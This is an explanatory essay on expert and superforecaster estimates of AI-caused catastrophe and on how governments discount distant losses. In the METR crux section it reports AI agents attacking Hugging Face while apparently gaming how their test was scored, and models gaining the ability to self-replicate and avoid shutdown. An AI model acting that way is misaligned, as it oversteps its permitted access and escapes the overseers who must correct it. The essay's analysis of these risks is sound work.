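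Weak or distorted concern could also keep people alive in miserable conditions. Farmers keep more than 20 billion chickens alive at any time because people like to eat them. An AI whose goal involved people, such as getting high ratings from as many of them as possible, might have a strong reason to prevent human extinction but no reason to let anyone live freely.

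## When it could happen, according to forecasters

Whether AI would kill people or keep them alive, governments also need to know roughly when it could do either. Nobody can calculate the date, so the best evidence is careful forecasters' numerical estimates, which differ by centuries.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included subject experts and *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of highly accurate short-range predictions. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and superforecasters at 0.38 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. Neither group persuaded the other. Some critics said that the two sides had not talked enough, or that the people who could best explain the danger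 had not taken part, so the institute ran another study to test these explanations.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In 2024 the institute published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an *adversarial collaboration*, a project where opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two subject experts) and 11 experts who were worried about AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each sceptic also had a video call with a worried expert, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

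The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Median forecast by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The debate explained little of even this small change in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap either, since at the end of the project each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group used.

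The study had only 22 participants, so the medians are weak evidence of what superforecasters or AI researchers in general believe. The sceptics had all given AI extinction less than a 1 percent chance in the earlier tournament. The researchers began their search for the concerned group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study and also funds AI safety research. They needed people who disagreed because they wanted to explain a disagreement, but different participants would have produced different numbers.

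Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what the sceptics' resistance to persuasion showed. One thought it counted against the case for concern that so many hours of argument had failed to persuade careful forecasters. A concerned participant replied that the organisers had picked these forecasters because they were sceptical. That is a fair objection, but the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, whom the organisers had not chosen for their views on AI, had hardly changed their minds either.

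### 2045 and 2450

The researchers also asked when, if ever, participants would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". This meant AI having at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

These dates are for displacement, and the question doesn't specify whether people would be alive or content. A reader pointed out that the wording would cover people who chose to follow AI advisers that actually served their interests, people who gradually turned themselves into AI, and people who handed their resources to successors they had carefully selected. The researchers agreed that their wording was "highly imperfect" and allowed for both good and bad outcomes. A person could therefore answer 2045 and welcome the displacement,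 as Sutton might.

The definition of existential catastrophe, by contrast, is too narrow. If AI seized power, killed a billion people and let the rest live on under its control, the economy might grow and the population would stay far above a million, so the forecast would not count it. The same reader thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected. Neither question measures how likely people are to lose control permanently.

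The sceptics' date is surprising because they expected highly capable AI this century. They gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, while the concerned group gave 88 percent. The sceptics therefore expected at least 350 years to pass between AI surpassing people at nearly all mental work and AI being in charge.

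They offered several reasons for so long a delay:

- People might still be needed for the last few percent of tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars.
- Machines find physical skills harder than abstract ones, and AI would need physical skills to control resources.
- AI might run short of useful training data, since reading text can teach it only so much.
- Societies might develop powerful AI and then not use it widely, because of its cost or by agreement. The median sceptic gave this a 20 percent chance by 2100, against 4 percent in the concerned group.
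- People and AI might merge gradually, so that nobody could say one had displaced the other.

The first two are close to Lee's reasons for thinking that AI will need people for a long time, and even he guessed fifty years. Each could delay displacement by decades, but it is hard to see why any except a lasting agreement would hold for three and a half centuries. Some sceptics probably didn't mean their answers to be so exact. Three of the 11 answered "Never", which means they thought it more likely than not that AI would never displace people in this way. The median is the sixth answer in order, so one or two different answers might have moved it by a century or more.

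### Thirty percent in a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10, each caused by AI or its misuse. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance that at least one of these would happen within 1,000 years, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent.

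A risk of 30 percent in 1,000 years sounds large, but it can be very small in any one year. If the yearly risk is always p, the chance of avoiding disaster for the whole period is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.7 gives

p = 1 − 0.7^(1/1000) ≈ 0.00036,

or about 0.036 percent a year. Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the risk adds up to

1 − 0.7^(74/1000) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 percent. This is more than twenty times the sceptics' 0.12 percent, but the two figures don't contradict each other, because they refer to different events. A war fought with AI weapons that killed half of humanity would belong in the 2.6 percent. It would not belong in the 0.12 percent, because four billion people would be left to rebuild.

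The sceptics did not in fact spread the risk evenly. The researchers asked for separate forecasts for three periods:

| At least one very bad outcome | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None in 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100 percent because each figure is a separate median. Their risk before 2100 is nearly three times what it would be if the total were spread evenly over time, and about half of the total falls before 2200. The sceptics expected change to be slow but still saw a lot of danger in the next few lifetimes, and one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

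The two groups disagree about how severe the harm could be, as well as when it could happen. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the sceptics gave a probability of 0.12 percent and the concerned group gave 20 percent. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, they gave 7.6 and 35 percent. The concerned group's figure falls from 167 times the sceptics' to less than five times, but the gap in percentage points grows from about 20 to about 27. It shrinks to 10 only when the period is extended to 1,000 years. Much of the agreement therefore comes from counting disasters that people would survive. The groups remained far apart on extinction itself, with the concerned group giving a 12 percent chance that AI would deliberately cause it by 2100 and the sceptics giving 0.02 percent.

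The sceptics doubted that AI would kill most of humanity, let alone the last few survivors, whom Vermeer's team stressed would be hard to reach. When the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic answered 1 percent and the median concerned participant 32 percent.

### What divided the groups

The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes. For AI to cause human extinction by 2100, it would have to become far more capable than people, acquire goals that conflicted with their survival, escape control and find a way to kill everyone, all within one lifetime. The concerned group reasoned from the history of species. Many large mammals died out when humans spread across the continents, so the group saw the arrival of something more intelligent than people as an immediate emergency.

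The sceptics said many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while the concerned group said many things would have to go right for it to survive. Multiplying probabilities doesn't settle the disagreement, because it makes extinction look unlikely on the sceptics' account and survival look unlikely on the concerned group's. The result depends on which outcome a person treats as the default, and the history of technology and the history of mammals suggest different defaults.

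The groups also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with many steps. MIRI's, for example, goes from how AI is trained, to the goals it might acquire, to what it would do with power. The concerned participants were willing to base forecasts on such arguments. The sceptics wanted to see AI behave dangerously in the real world first, because long arguments about the future have often turned out wrong. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that the difference might come from what each group predicts rather than from temperament, since people who predict something unprecedented have to rely on theory, while people who expect more of the same can point to the past. Another reader accepted this explanation but replied that it doesn't make long arguments more reliable.

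Some forecasters may be more worried about AI partly because they expect more disasters of every kind. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines how superforecasters and experts, after exchanging arguments, rated the risk of a kind of catastrophe that seemed unrelated to AI. The third of respondents who were most worried about AI gave such a catastrophe a 0.14 percent chance by 2100, while the least worried third gave it 0.01 percent.

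The paper concludes that the experts are more likely to be too pessimistic than the superforecasters are to be too optimistic, because forecasting tournaments punish excessive optimism. Tournaments do this for ordinary questions, but disasters on this scale almost never happen during a tournament. A forecaster who always predicts that they won't happen will therefore rarely lose points, even if those predictions are badly wrong over a century.

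### Why events before 2030 would change few minds

The participants proposed about 250 *cruxes*, events that could happen by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. The researchers turned the most promising into questions. Participants then said how likely each event was and what they would forecast for 2100 if it happened.

Most of the events would have made little difference to the forecasts. Fast economic growth in the United States, government testing of AI models and AI that wrote successful apps would not have changed the median participant's forecast in either group. AI that solved new mathematical problems would have had no effect on the median sceptic's forecast and little on the median concerned participant's. So neither group would have treated a result like Claude's reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as strong evidence about extinction, although Wang saw it as a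 reason for alarm.

Each group would have learned most from changes of opinion on its own side. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25 to 6 percent, while the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics were more interested in whether superforecasters would become more worried.

The question whose answer could do most to bring the groups together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude that the best AI models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance and the median concerned participant 25 percent.

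Two participants show how little even this question would achieve. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9 percent, so they were 22.7 points apart. (The names are pseudonyms.) If the answer was yes, Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly move, which would leave them about 30.3 points apart. If it was no, Yael would relax and the gap would be about 19.2 points. Combining their views on how likely a yes was gives 22 percent, so they could expect a gap of about

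0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

roughly one point smaller than before. The groups would come closer mainly if nothing happened and the concerned group calmed down.

Part of the reason is mathematical, since a forecast should already include whatever the forecaster expects to learn. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is a 20 percent chance of soon putting it at 1 percent, because that possibility alone would make their forecast 0.2 percent today. The chance can be at most 10 percent. Sceptics with very low forecasts therefore had to expect only small changes, but they would still respond to a real surprise, and said a yes on the METR question would raise their forecast tenfold, to 1 percent.

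By late 2026 the evidence had made a yes more likely. In the AI Security Institute's tests, models had become much better at the steps they would need to survive without human help, but only in controlled conditions, and the question is about the real world. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted outside the laboratory, but METR's investigation found that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how their test was scored, and OpenAI contained them. Neither case meets all the conditions, but the question remains open for four more years, and the sceptics' estimate of 1 percent now looks too low.

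Finding that models have the three abilities might also be less decisive than it seems. One sceptic said that models might only barely have them, and that the discovery would lead people to build better safeguards. Some concerned participants would even be reassured, because the evaluators would have caught the danger in time.

### Dates for capable AI

Most published "AI timelines" give dates for what AI will be able to do, not for when it will have power over people. Much of the time until 2450, the sceptics' forecast date, falls between the two.

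*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Asked to consider "feasibility, not adoption", they gave a combined forecast of a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. The date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so the release of ChatGPT and its successors seems to have strongly influenced the researchers' forecasts.

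Other respondents to the same survey put the date when machines would be able to do every *job* better and more cheaply at 2116. A job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet this date is 69 years later than the one for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The job question came after questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded people how much there is to automate. Answers also depended on the form of the question. People asked for the year in which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task gave a date 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for particular years implied one 34 years away.

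The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. An expert who held both median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 percent. The superforecasters gave the earlier date even though they tend to be less worried about extinction.

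| Who | What they forecast | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, 2023 | AI has displaced people | 2045 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI can do every task | 2047 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI can do every job | 2116 |
| Sceptics, 2023 | AI has displaced people | 2450 |

The concerned group expected AI to displace people slightly before AI researchers expected it to be able to do everything people do. The two groups answered different questions, but the comparison suggests that the concerned group expected almost no delay between AI gaining that ability and displacing people. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think institutions adopt technology slowly, would expect a long delay.

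Another way to estimate dates is to measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives this "time horizon" as under 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and more than 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

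The horizon would have to double seven more times to grow from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours. According to METR's January figures, it had doubled about every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Seven doublings would take 1.7 years at the faster rate and almost four years at the slower one.

METR warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours, so nobody knows whether the trend is continuing. A model that fails half the time is also of limited use to a hospital or a bank, and software tasks are unusually easy for AI to practise because a computer can check the result. The trend is good evidence that AI can work alone for much longer than it could in 2023, but predicting replacement also requires assumptions about robots, laws, ownership and what people will allow.

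The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, describes superintelligence arriving in 2027 and, in one of its endings, wiping out humanity around 2030. In December 2025 the project published a slower forecast, with superintelligence in about 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* notes that the new version gives no date for AI dominating humanity. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said progress had been "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

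### One person's percentage

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He added that the company was "trying its best". He spoke after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

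A risk of 10 percent in ten years is about 1.05 percent a year, nearly thirty times the yearly risk in the thousand-year example, although Hubinger was talking only about everyone dying. He knows more than most people about how companies train and test their models, which helps in judging whether a model is likely to be misaligned, but helps less in judging whether it could kill everyone, including people in remote areas. Other informed people give very different figures. At the end of the 2023 study, forecasts for existential catastrophe by 2100 ranged from 2.4 to 55 percent within the concerned group alone.

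Many AI researchers share some of his worry. Depending on how the question was worded, 38 to 51 percent of those surveyed by Grace and colleagues saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But the question was not limited to a ten-year period, and 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

A single percentage also hides how much its author doesn't know. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, explains this with a die that certainly has a star on one side, may have one on three others, and has none on the remaining two. The chance of rolling a star is 1 in 6 if only the known star is counted, and 4 in 6 if every possible star is. Both numbers are correct answers to different questions, and the gap between them shows how much could be learned by looking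 at the three uncertain sides.

CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes more from ignorance than from chance. It suggests reporting two numbers, which mathematicians call *belief* and *plausibility*. A forecaster might then say that the evidence firmly supports a 1 percent risk of extinction but can't rule out 30 percent. This would be harder to quote than a single estimate of 10 percent, but it would help a minister decide whether to spend money on safeguards or on more research.

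### The record of long-range forecasts

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled quickly. Even in a later online competition, which compared them with other forecasters over six years, the average question stayed open for only 214 days, and the year 2450 is about 700 times as far away. Rosenberg and colleagues report that most evidence on such forecasting comes from geopolitical questions of up to two years. They also cite research by Philip Tetlock, a co-author of their study, and others. It found that experts could beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on at least some kinds of question, though they were much less accurate than over two years. No comparable evidence exists for forecasts of a century or more.

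Several participants said the forecasts were uncertain. One described a forecast as a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and another thought long-term forecasts of this kind were very unreliable.

Forecasters' record on AI is mixed even over short periods. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, reports that a 2025 follow-up found both groups had badly underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7 percent to the benchmark results that AI later achieved.

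Forecasters have also expected progress too soon. Warwick suggested in 1997 that robots might match human intelligence within ten years. AI researchers dated 18 milestones in 2016, and Grace and colleagues found that later respondents put 15 of them further in the future. These respondents also expected machines to replace surgeons, shop assistants and truck drivers later than the 2016 respondents had, but to replace AI researchers sooner. AI has tended to do better in tests than forecasters expected and to take longer to do physical work. This fits the sceptics' claim that there is a large gap between ability and power, but it also means the sceptics' own forecasts of ability were too cautious.

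Most of the questions from the 2023 study will have answers by the end of 2030, which will show which group predicted the short run better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should count. If a group is right about 2030 because it understands AI, its view of 2100 would deserve more trust. But if little happens in those seven years, a group could be right only because it always expects little to happen. Such a group would usually be right but would fail to predict a major change.

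## How much a distant loss should count in present decisions

Economists usually give a gain or loss less weight the further away it is, which they call discounting. If the *discount rate* is r a year, a loss t years from now has the weight

1 / (1 + r)^t

At an annual discount rate of 3 percent, a loss of $100 next year counts as about $97 today. The discount compounds, so a loss of $100 in 19 years counts as about $57.

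In the 2023 forecasting study, the concerned group's median date for AI displacing people was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Seen from 2026, these dates are 19 and 424 years away. If displacement would be a loss at all, which successionists dispute, it would have these weights:

| Discount rate | Weight in 2045 | Weight in 2450 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.015 |
| 3% | 0.57 | 0.0000036 |

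At a 3 percent annual discount rate, policy arguments depend almost entirely on when the loss is expected. A loss of $1 trillion in 2045 counts as $570 billion today, while the same loss in 2450 counts as $3.6 million. Even a 1 percent chance of the 2045 loss therefore counts about 1,600 times as much as the certainty of the 2450 loss.

Without discounting, a death in 2450 counts as much as a death in 2045. Extinction in 2045 would still be worse in one respect than extinction in 2450, because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who would otherwise be born between those dates.

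### Why money loses weight and lives may not

British officials compare public projects using a manual called the Green Book. In its February 2026 edition, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) built the rate from several parts:

r = δ + μg + L

The first part, δ, is impatience, the preference for having good things sooner. The Treasury set it at 0.5 percent. The second part, μg, reflects the expectation that people will be richer in future and so get less out of an extra pound. The Treasury assumed that consumption per person would grow by g = 2 percent a year. It set μ, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, at 1, so £100 is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The last part, L, is a 1 percent allowance for catastrophes and other risks that officials don't normally include in their calculations. The total is 3.5 percent.

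AI could greatly change the second part. If consumption grew by 10 percent a year because of AI, the formula would give a discount rate of 11.5 percent, and a financial loss in 2045 would count for about an eighth of its size. Expecting such growth is therefore a reason to worry less about distant financial losses. But the formula uses average consumption. If AI made its owners rich and everyone else poor, the average would rise even though most people needed each pound more.

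HM Treasury left out the wealth effect for health and life and discounted them at only 1.5 percent, because a rich person may get little from another £100 but still values another year alive. York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* also points out that people can't save health as they can money.

Impatience is also hard to defend when one generation decides for another. A person who prefers a holiday this year to one next year is choosing for himself, but someone born in 2420 has no say in choices made in 2026. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate change, concluded that such impatience was not ethically defensible where it involved large, irreversible losses for future people. If officials discounted lives at 3 percent a year, they would count the deaths of 8.3 billion people in 2450 as about 30,000 deaths today.

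The allowance for catastrophe makes sense for a bridge, because a bridge has no value if nobody survives to use it. It makes less sense for a policy meant to prevent the catastrophe, because the policy would change the risk that the formula treats as fixed. The allowance also can't be a literal estimate of the yearly risk of extinction. If the whole 1 percent were that risk, humanity would have only a 48 percent chance of surviving until 2100.

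### The British rates

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the Treasury, recommended a lower rate. They reduced expected growth to 1.5 percent, raised μ to 1.25, and subtracted 0.5 percent because the possibility of an economic disaster makes it more valuable to set something aside. This gives

0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent,

which they rounded up to 2 percent after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. They then added 1 percent because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well anyway.

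The government adopted the resulting rate of 3 percent in the October 2026 Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Mark Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the Treasury wanted to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing". The government's reasons had nothing to do with AI.

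British discount rates fall in steps for longer periods because nobody knows what the right rate will be. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. A loss 100 years away would then have a weight of either 0.37 or 0.008, for an average of 0.19. A single rate of about 1.7 percent would give the same weight, even though the average of the two rates is 3 percent. As the period gets longer, the 5 percent case adds almost nothing to the average weight, so the equivalent single rate gets closer to 1 percent.

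Freeman and Groom recommended a special schedule for projects that help most when society is in serious trouble, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing large terrorist attacks. These would start at 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent. A programme to contain rogue AI agents would seem to fit that description, though a department would have to persuade the Treasury. The special schedule would make little difference to a loss in 2045 but a large one to a loss 125 years away:

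| Schedule | Weight in 2045 | Weight in 2151 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, February 2026 | 0.52 | 0.027 |
| Recommended for ordinary projects | 0.57 | 0.045 |
| Recommended for disaster prevention | 0.75 | 0.28 |

From 2018, HM Treasury limited British officials' standard calculation to 125 years, so displacement in 2450 would not have entered it. For projects lasting more than 50 years, the February guidance also asked officials to repeat their calculations without discounting for impatience, and it supplied rates for this test beyond year 300. Those rates would give a loss in 2450 a weight of about 0.0012, more than 300 times its weight at a constant 3 percent discount rate.

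Freeman and Groom would drop that test and stop using a fixed schedule after 125 years, because small errors in the rate compound. Lowering the rate from 3 to 2.5 percent raises the weight of a loss in 2045 by about a tenth, but it makes a loss in 2450 count nearly eight times as much. Beyond 125 years they recommend "explicit welfare analysis", which means working out how a project would affect people's lives. This is sensible, but officials would have to describe the people of 2450, which is even harder than choosing a rate.

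### The American rates and a million-year standard

In 2023, the U.S. Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, replaced its 2003 discount rates of 3 and 7 percent with a single rate of 2 percent, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The new rate was to fall gradually for effects after 2079. The Trump administration rescinded the new guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

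Two months later, OMB's director, Russell Vought, did the same for the separate guidance on federal programmes. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) reinstated a text from 1992, whose standard rate is 7 percent. At that rate, a loss in 2045 has a weight of 0.28, half its weight at 3 percent. The 2003 guidance allows but doesn't require regulators to add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations.

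The same AI law could pass a British government appraisal and fail an American one, even if officials in both countries agreed about what AI would do and when. The two appraisals would differ by a factor of two or three in the weight they give a danger expected in the 2040s. Estimates of the danger's probability differ by much more.

The United States has also set a rule for the next million years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first required the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, to meet its radiation limit for 10,000 years. In 2004 a federal court rejected that period because Congress had told the agency to follow the National Academy of Sciences' advice, and the academy had found that the highest doses might come much later. In 2008 the EPA extended the standard to a million years. It limits the dose to people living nearby to 15 millirem a year for the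 first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that. The later limit is about a third of what an average American receives from natural sources.

Discounting could not have produced such a rule. Even at a rate of 0.01 percent a year, harm a million years from now counts for practically nothing today, so the EPA limited the dose itself. The agency also avoided predicting the future of society by telling the Department of Energy to assume that human biology, technology and ways of life would stay as they are.

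Yucca Mountain shows that a government can take people in the far future seriously, at least on paper, since the repository has never opened. But its standard is a poor model for AI policy. Physicists know how fast plutonium decays, and a container buried today will still be in the rock in 10,000 years unless something moves it. A law on AI works only if people keep obeying it and AI continues to resemble what the law describes. The Yucca Mountain calculation is possible because it assumes that technology stays the same, which a calculation about AI can't do because changes in technology are what it has to assess.

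### Whether anything done now would last

A person who gives lives in 2450 full weight still has to show that a law passed in 2026 would help them. Suppose the effect of a law fades by 5 percent a year, because companies find ways around it, courts reinterpret it and technology changes. After 19 years, the remaining share is

0.95^19 ≈ 0.38.

If the effect of a present action fades by 5 percent a year, less than one part in two billion of it remains after 424 years. This fading changes the calculation in almost the same way as a 5 percent discount rate, even though it involves no judgment about the value of future people.

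Some effects might not fade. *Lock-in* is a long-lasting state of affairs that later generations cannot undo. Suppose a law's effect has a 95 percent chance of fading at 5 percent a year and a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent. After 424 years, the expected effect is still 5 percent of the original, almost all of it from the chance of lock-in. For people who care about 2450, the important question is therefore which decisions might be permanent.

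Extinction is the clearest case of a permanent loss. Other cases are a dictatorship whose AI police never retire or change sides, and an early division of property in space that the owners can defend forever.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher William MacAskill co-wrote, gives a reason to expect many such decisions soon. It argues that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, whereas AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched human effort. People would not think any faster, so they would have less time for each decision. At ten times the speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

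MacAskill and his co-author accept that some of these problems could be left for later, when AI might help to solve them, but they think others need attention before then. An agreement to share power, for instance, is easier to reach before anybody knows who will have it. They also suggest spreading data centres across democratic countries, so that no single government or company controls them, and starting work on laws for property in space and for the rights of digital beings. This version of the closing-window argument applies even if AI stays obedient.

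Ordinary discounting handles permanent decisions badly because it treats a project as a choice that officials make once. Freeman and Groom say that "extinction or lock-in" calls for *real options* analysis, which puts a value on being able to change a decision later. Suppose a city would gain £100 million by handing its power grid to an AI system permanently, or £90 million by doing so reversibly. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault that would cost £500 million unless the city reversed the decision. The permanent arrangement is then worth £50 million on average, while the reversible one is still worth £90 million. The city should give up the extra £10 million to keep the ability to reverse, even though it will probably never use it.

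### The objection that nobody can foresee what will last

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, rejects the claim that concern for the very long run justifies delaying AI. People struggle to predict a policy's effects over a few decades, even in fields with plenty of data, so he doesn't believe anyone could know them over billions of years. Supporters of delay would have to show that its effects won't fade or cancel out over time.

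Rapid progress makes this objection stronger. How far ahead people can predict probably depends on how much changes rather than on how many years go by. If AI made the economy grow ten times as fast, a forecaster who can now predict a few decades ahead might manage only a few years. The acceleration that MacAskill's paper describes would therefore make lasting decisions more common and their results harder to predict.

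The American Constitution shows that people can make a rule last without knowing what its effects will be. Its framers gave every state two senators and made that rule almost impossible to amend, and it has lasted for more than two centuries. But in 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest, and today it has nearly 70 times as many.

Barnett's objection has less force against measures that keep people's options open, because these don't depend on knowing what later generations will want. It also has less force where the lasting effect is extinction, because we can know that extinction would be permanent without forecasting later politics. But the case for a particular delay still needs evidence that it would make extinction less likely, and a badly designed delay might only let a less careful company take the lead.

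His conclusion depends on distant effects being unpredictable. Even if they are, the foreseeable effects on people alive today still count, and these could favour either side because AI might cure diseases or kill people.

### Thorstad's calculation

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people overstate the value of preventing extinction, even if future lives count fully. He points out that humanity must survive every later century as well as this one, so saving it from one danger achieves little if another is likely to wipe it out soon afterwards.

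Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century. If r never changes, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r)/r.

At a 20 percent risk of extinction each century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f, while leaving every later century as dangerous as before, adds f × v, where v is the value of one century of human life. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20 percent or 1 percent. When the risk is higher, halving it prevents more extinctions, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

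The result changes greatly if risk is unusually high this century and much lower afterwards, which philosophers call the *time of perils* hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect about 1,000 more, so halving the present risk adds an expected 100 centuries instead of half a century.

Thorstad thinks supporters of this view have not given good enough reasons to believe that the danger will fall so far and stay low for so long. Some expect people to become safer by settling other planets, but a hostile superintelligence could follow them. Others expect a well-behaved superintelligence to protect humanity from everything else. That might work, but the value of preventing an AI catastrophe would then depend on an optimistic forecast about later AI.

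The concerned forecasters expected the danger from AI to fall sharply after 2100, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts, while the sceptical forecasters expected it to continue. On Thorstad's reasoning, this difference alone should lead the concerned group to see far more value in surviving this century, even without its higher estimate of the risk.

In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad adds that many estimates assume an enormous future population. Birth rates below the replacement level make that assumption look doubtful, unless the population consists mostly of digital minds. Preventing extinction would still matter a great deal, since even half a century of human life includes the lives of most people now living.

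### Spending that present lives would justify

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments don't need to settle how much distant losses count to justify preventing catastrophes. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025) makes the case with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only the lives of a government's present citizens. If people in 2450 counted as much as people today, and there might be trillions of them, a government should be willing to impoverish its citizens for a tiny reduction in risk. No democracy would accept that, so Shulman and Thornley look for an argument that voters could accept.

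American agencies already put a price on small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*, and the agencies use figures somewhat above $10 million.

Shulman and Thornley estimate that measures costing less than $400 billion could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The measures would cover pandemics, nuclear war and AI. For 340 million Americans, that reduction would save 340,000 lives on average. At $10 million per life, the benefit is $3.4 trillion, more than eight times the cost.

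The discount rate hardly affects this result. Even if all the prevented deaths would have happened ten years from now, the benefit would still be $2.5 trillion at 3 percent and $1.7 trillion at 7 percent. The result depends on how large the risk is and how much the money would reduce it. The sceptics in the 2023 study put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, or roughly 0.016 percent a decade. Removing all of that risk would be worth about $530 billion to Americans. Removing a tenth of it would be worth $53 billion, so a sceptic could accept Shulman and Thornley's whole method and still reject their budget.

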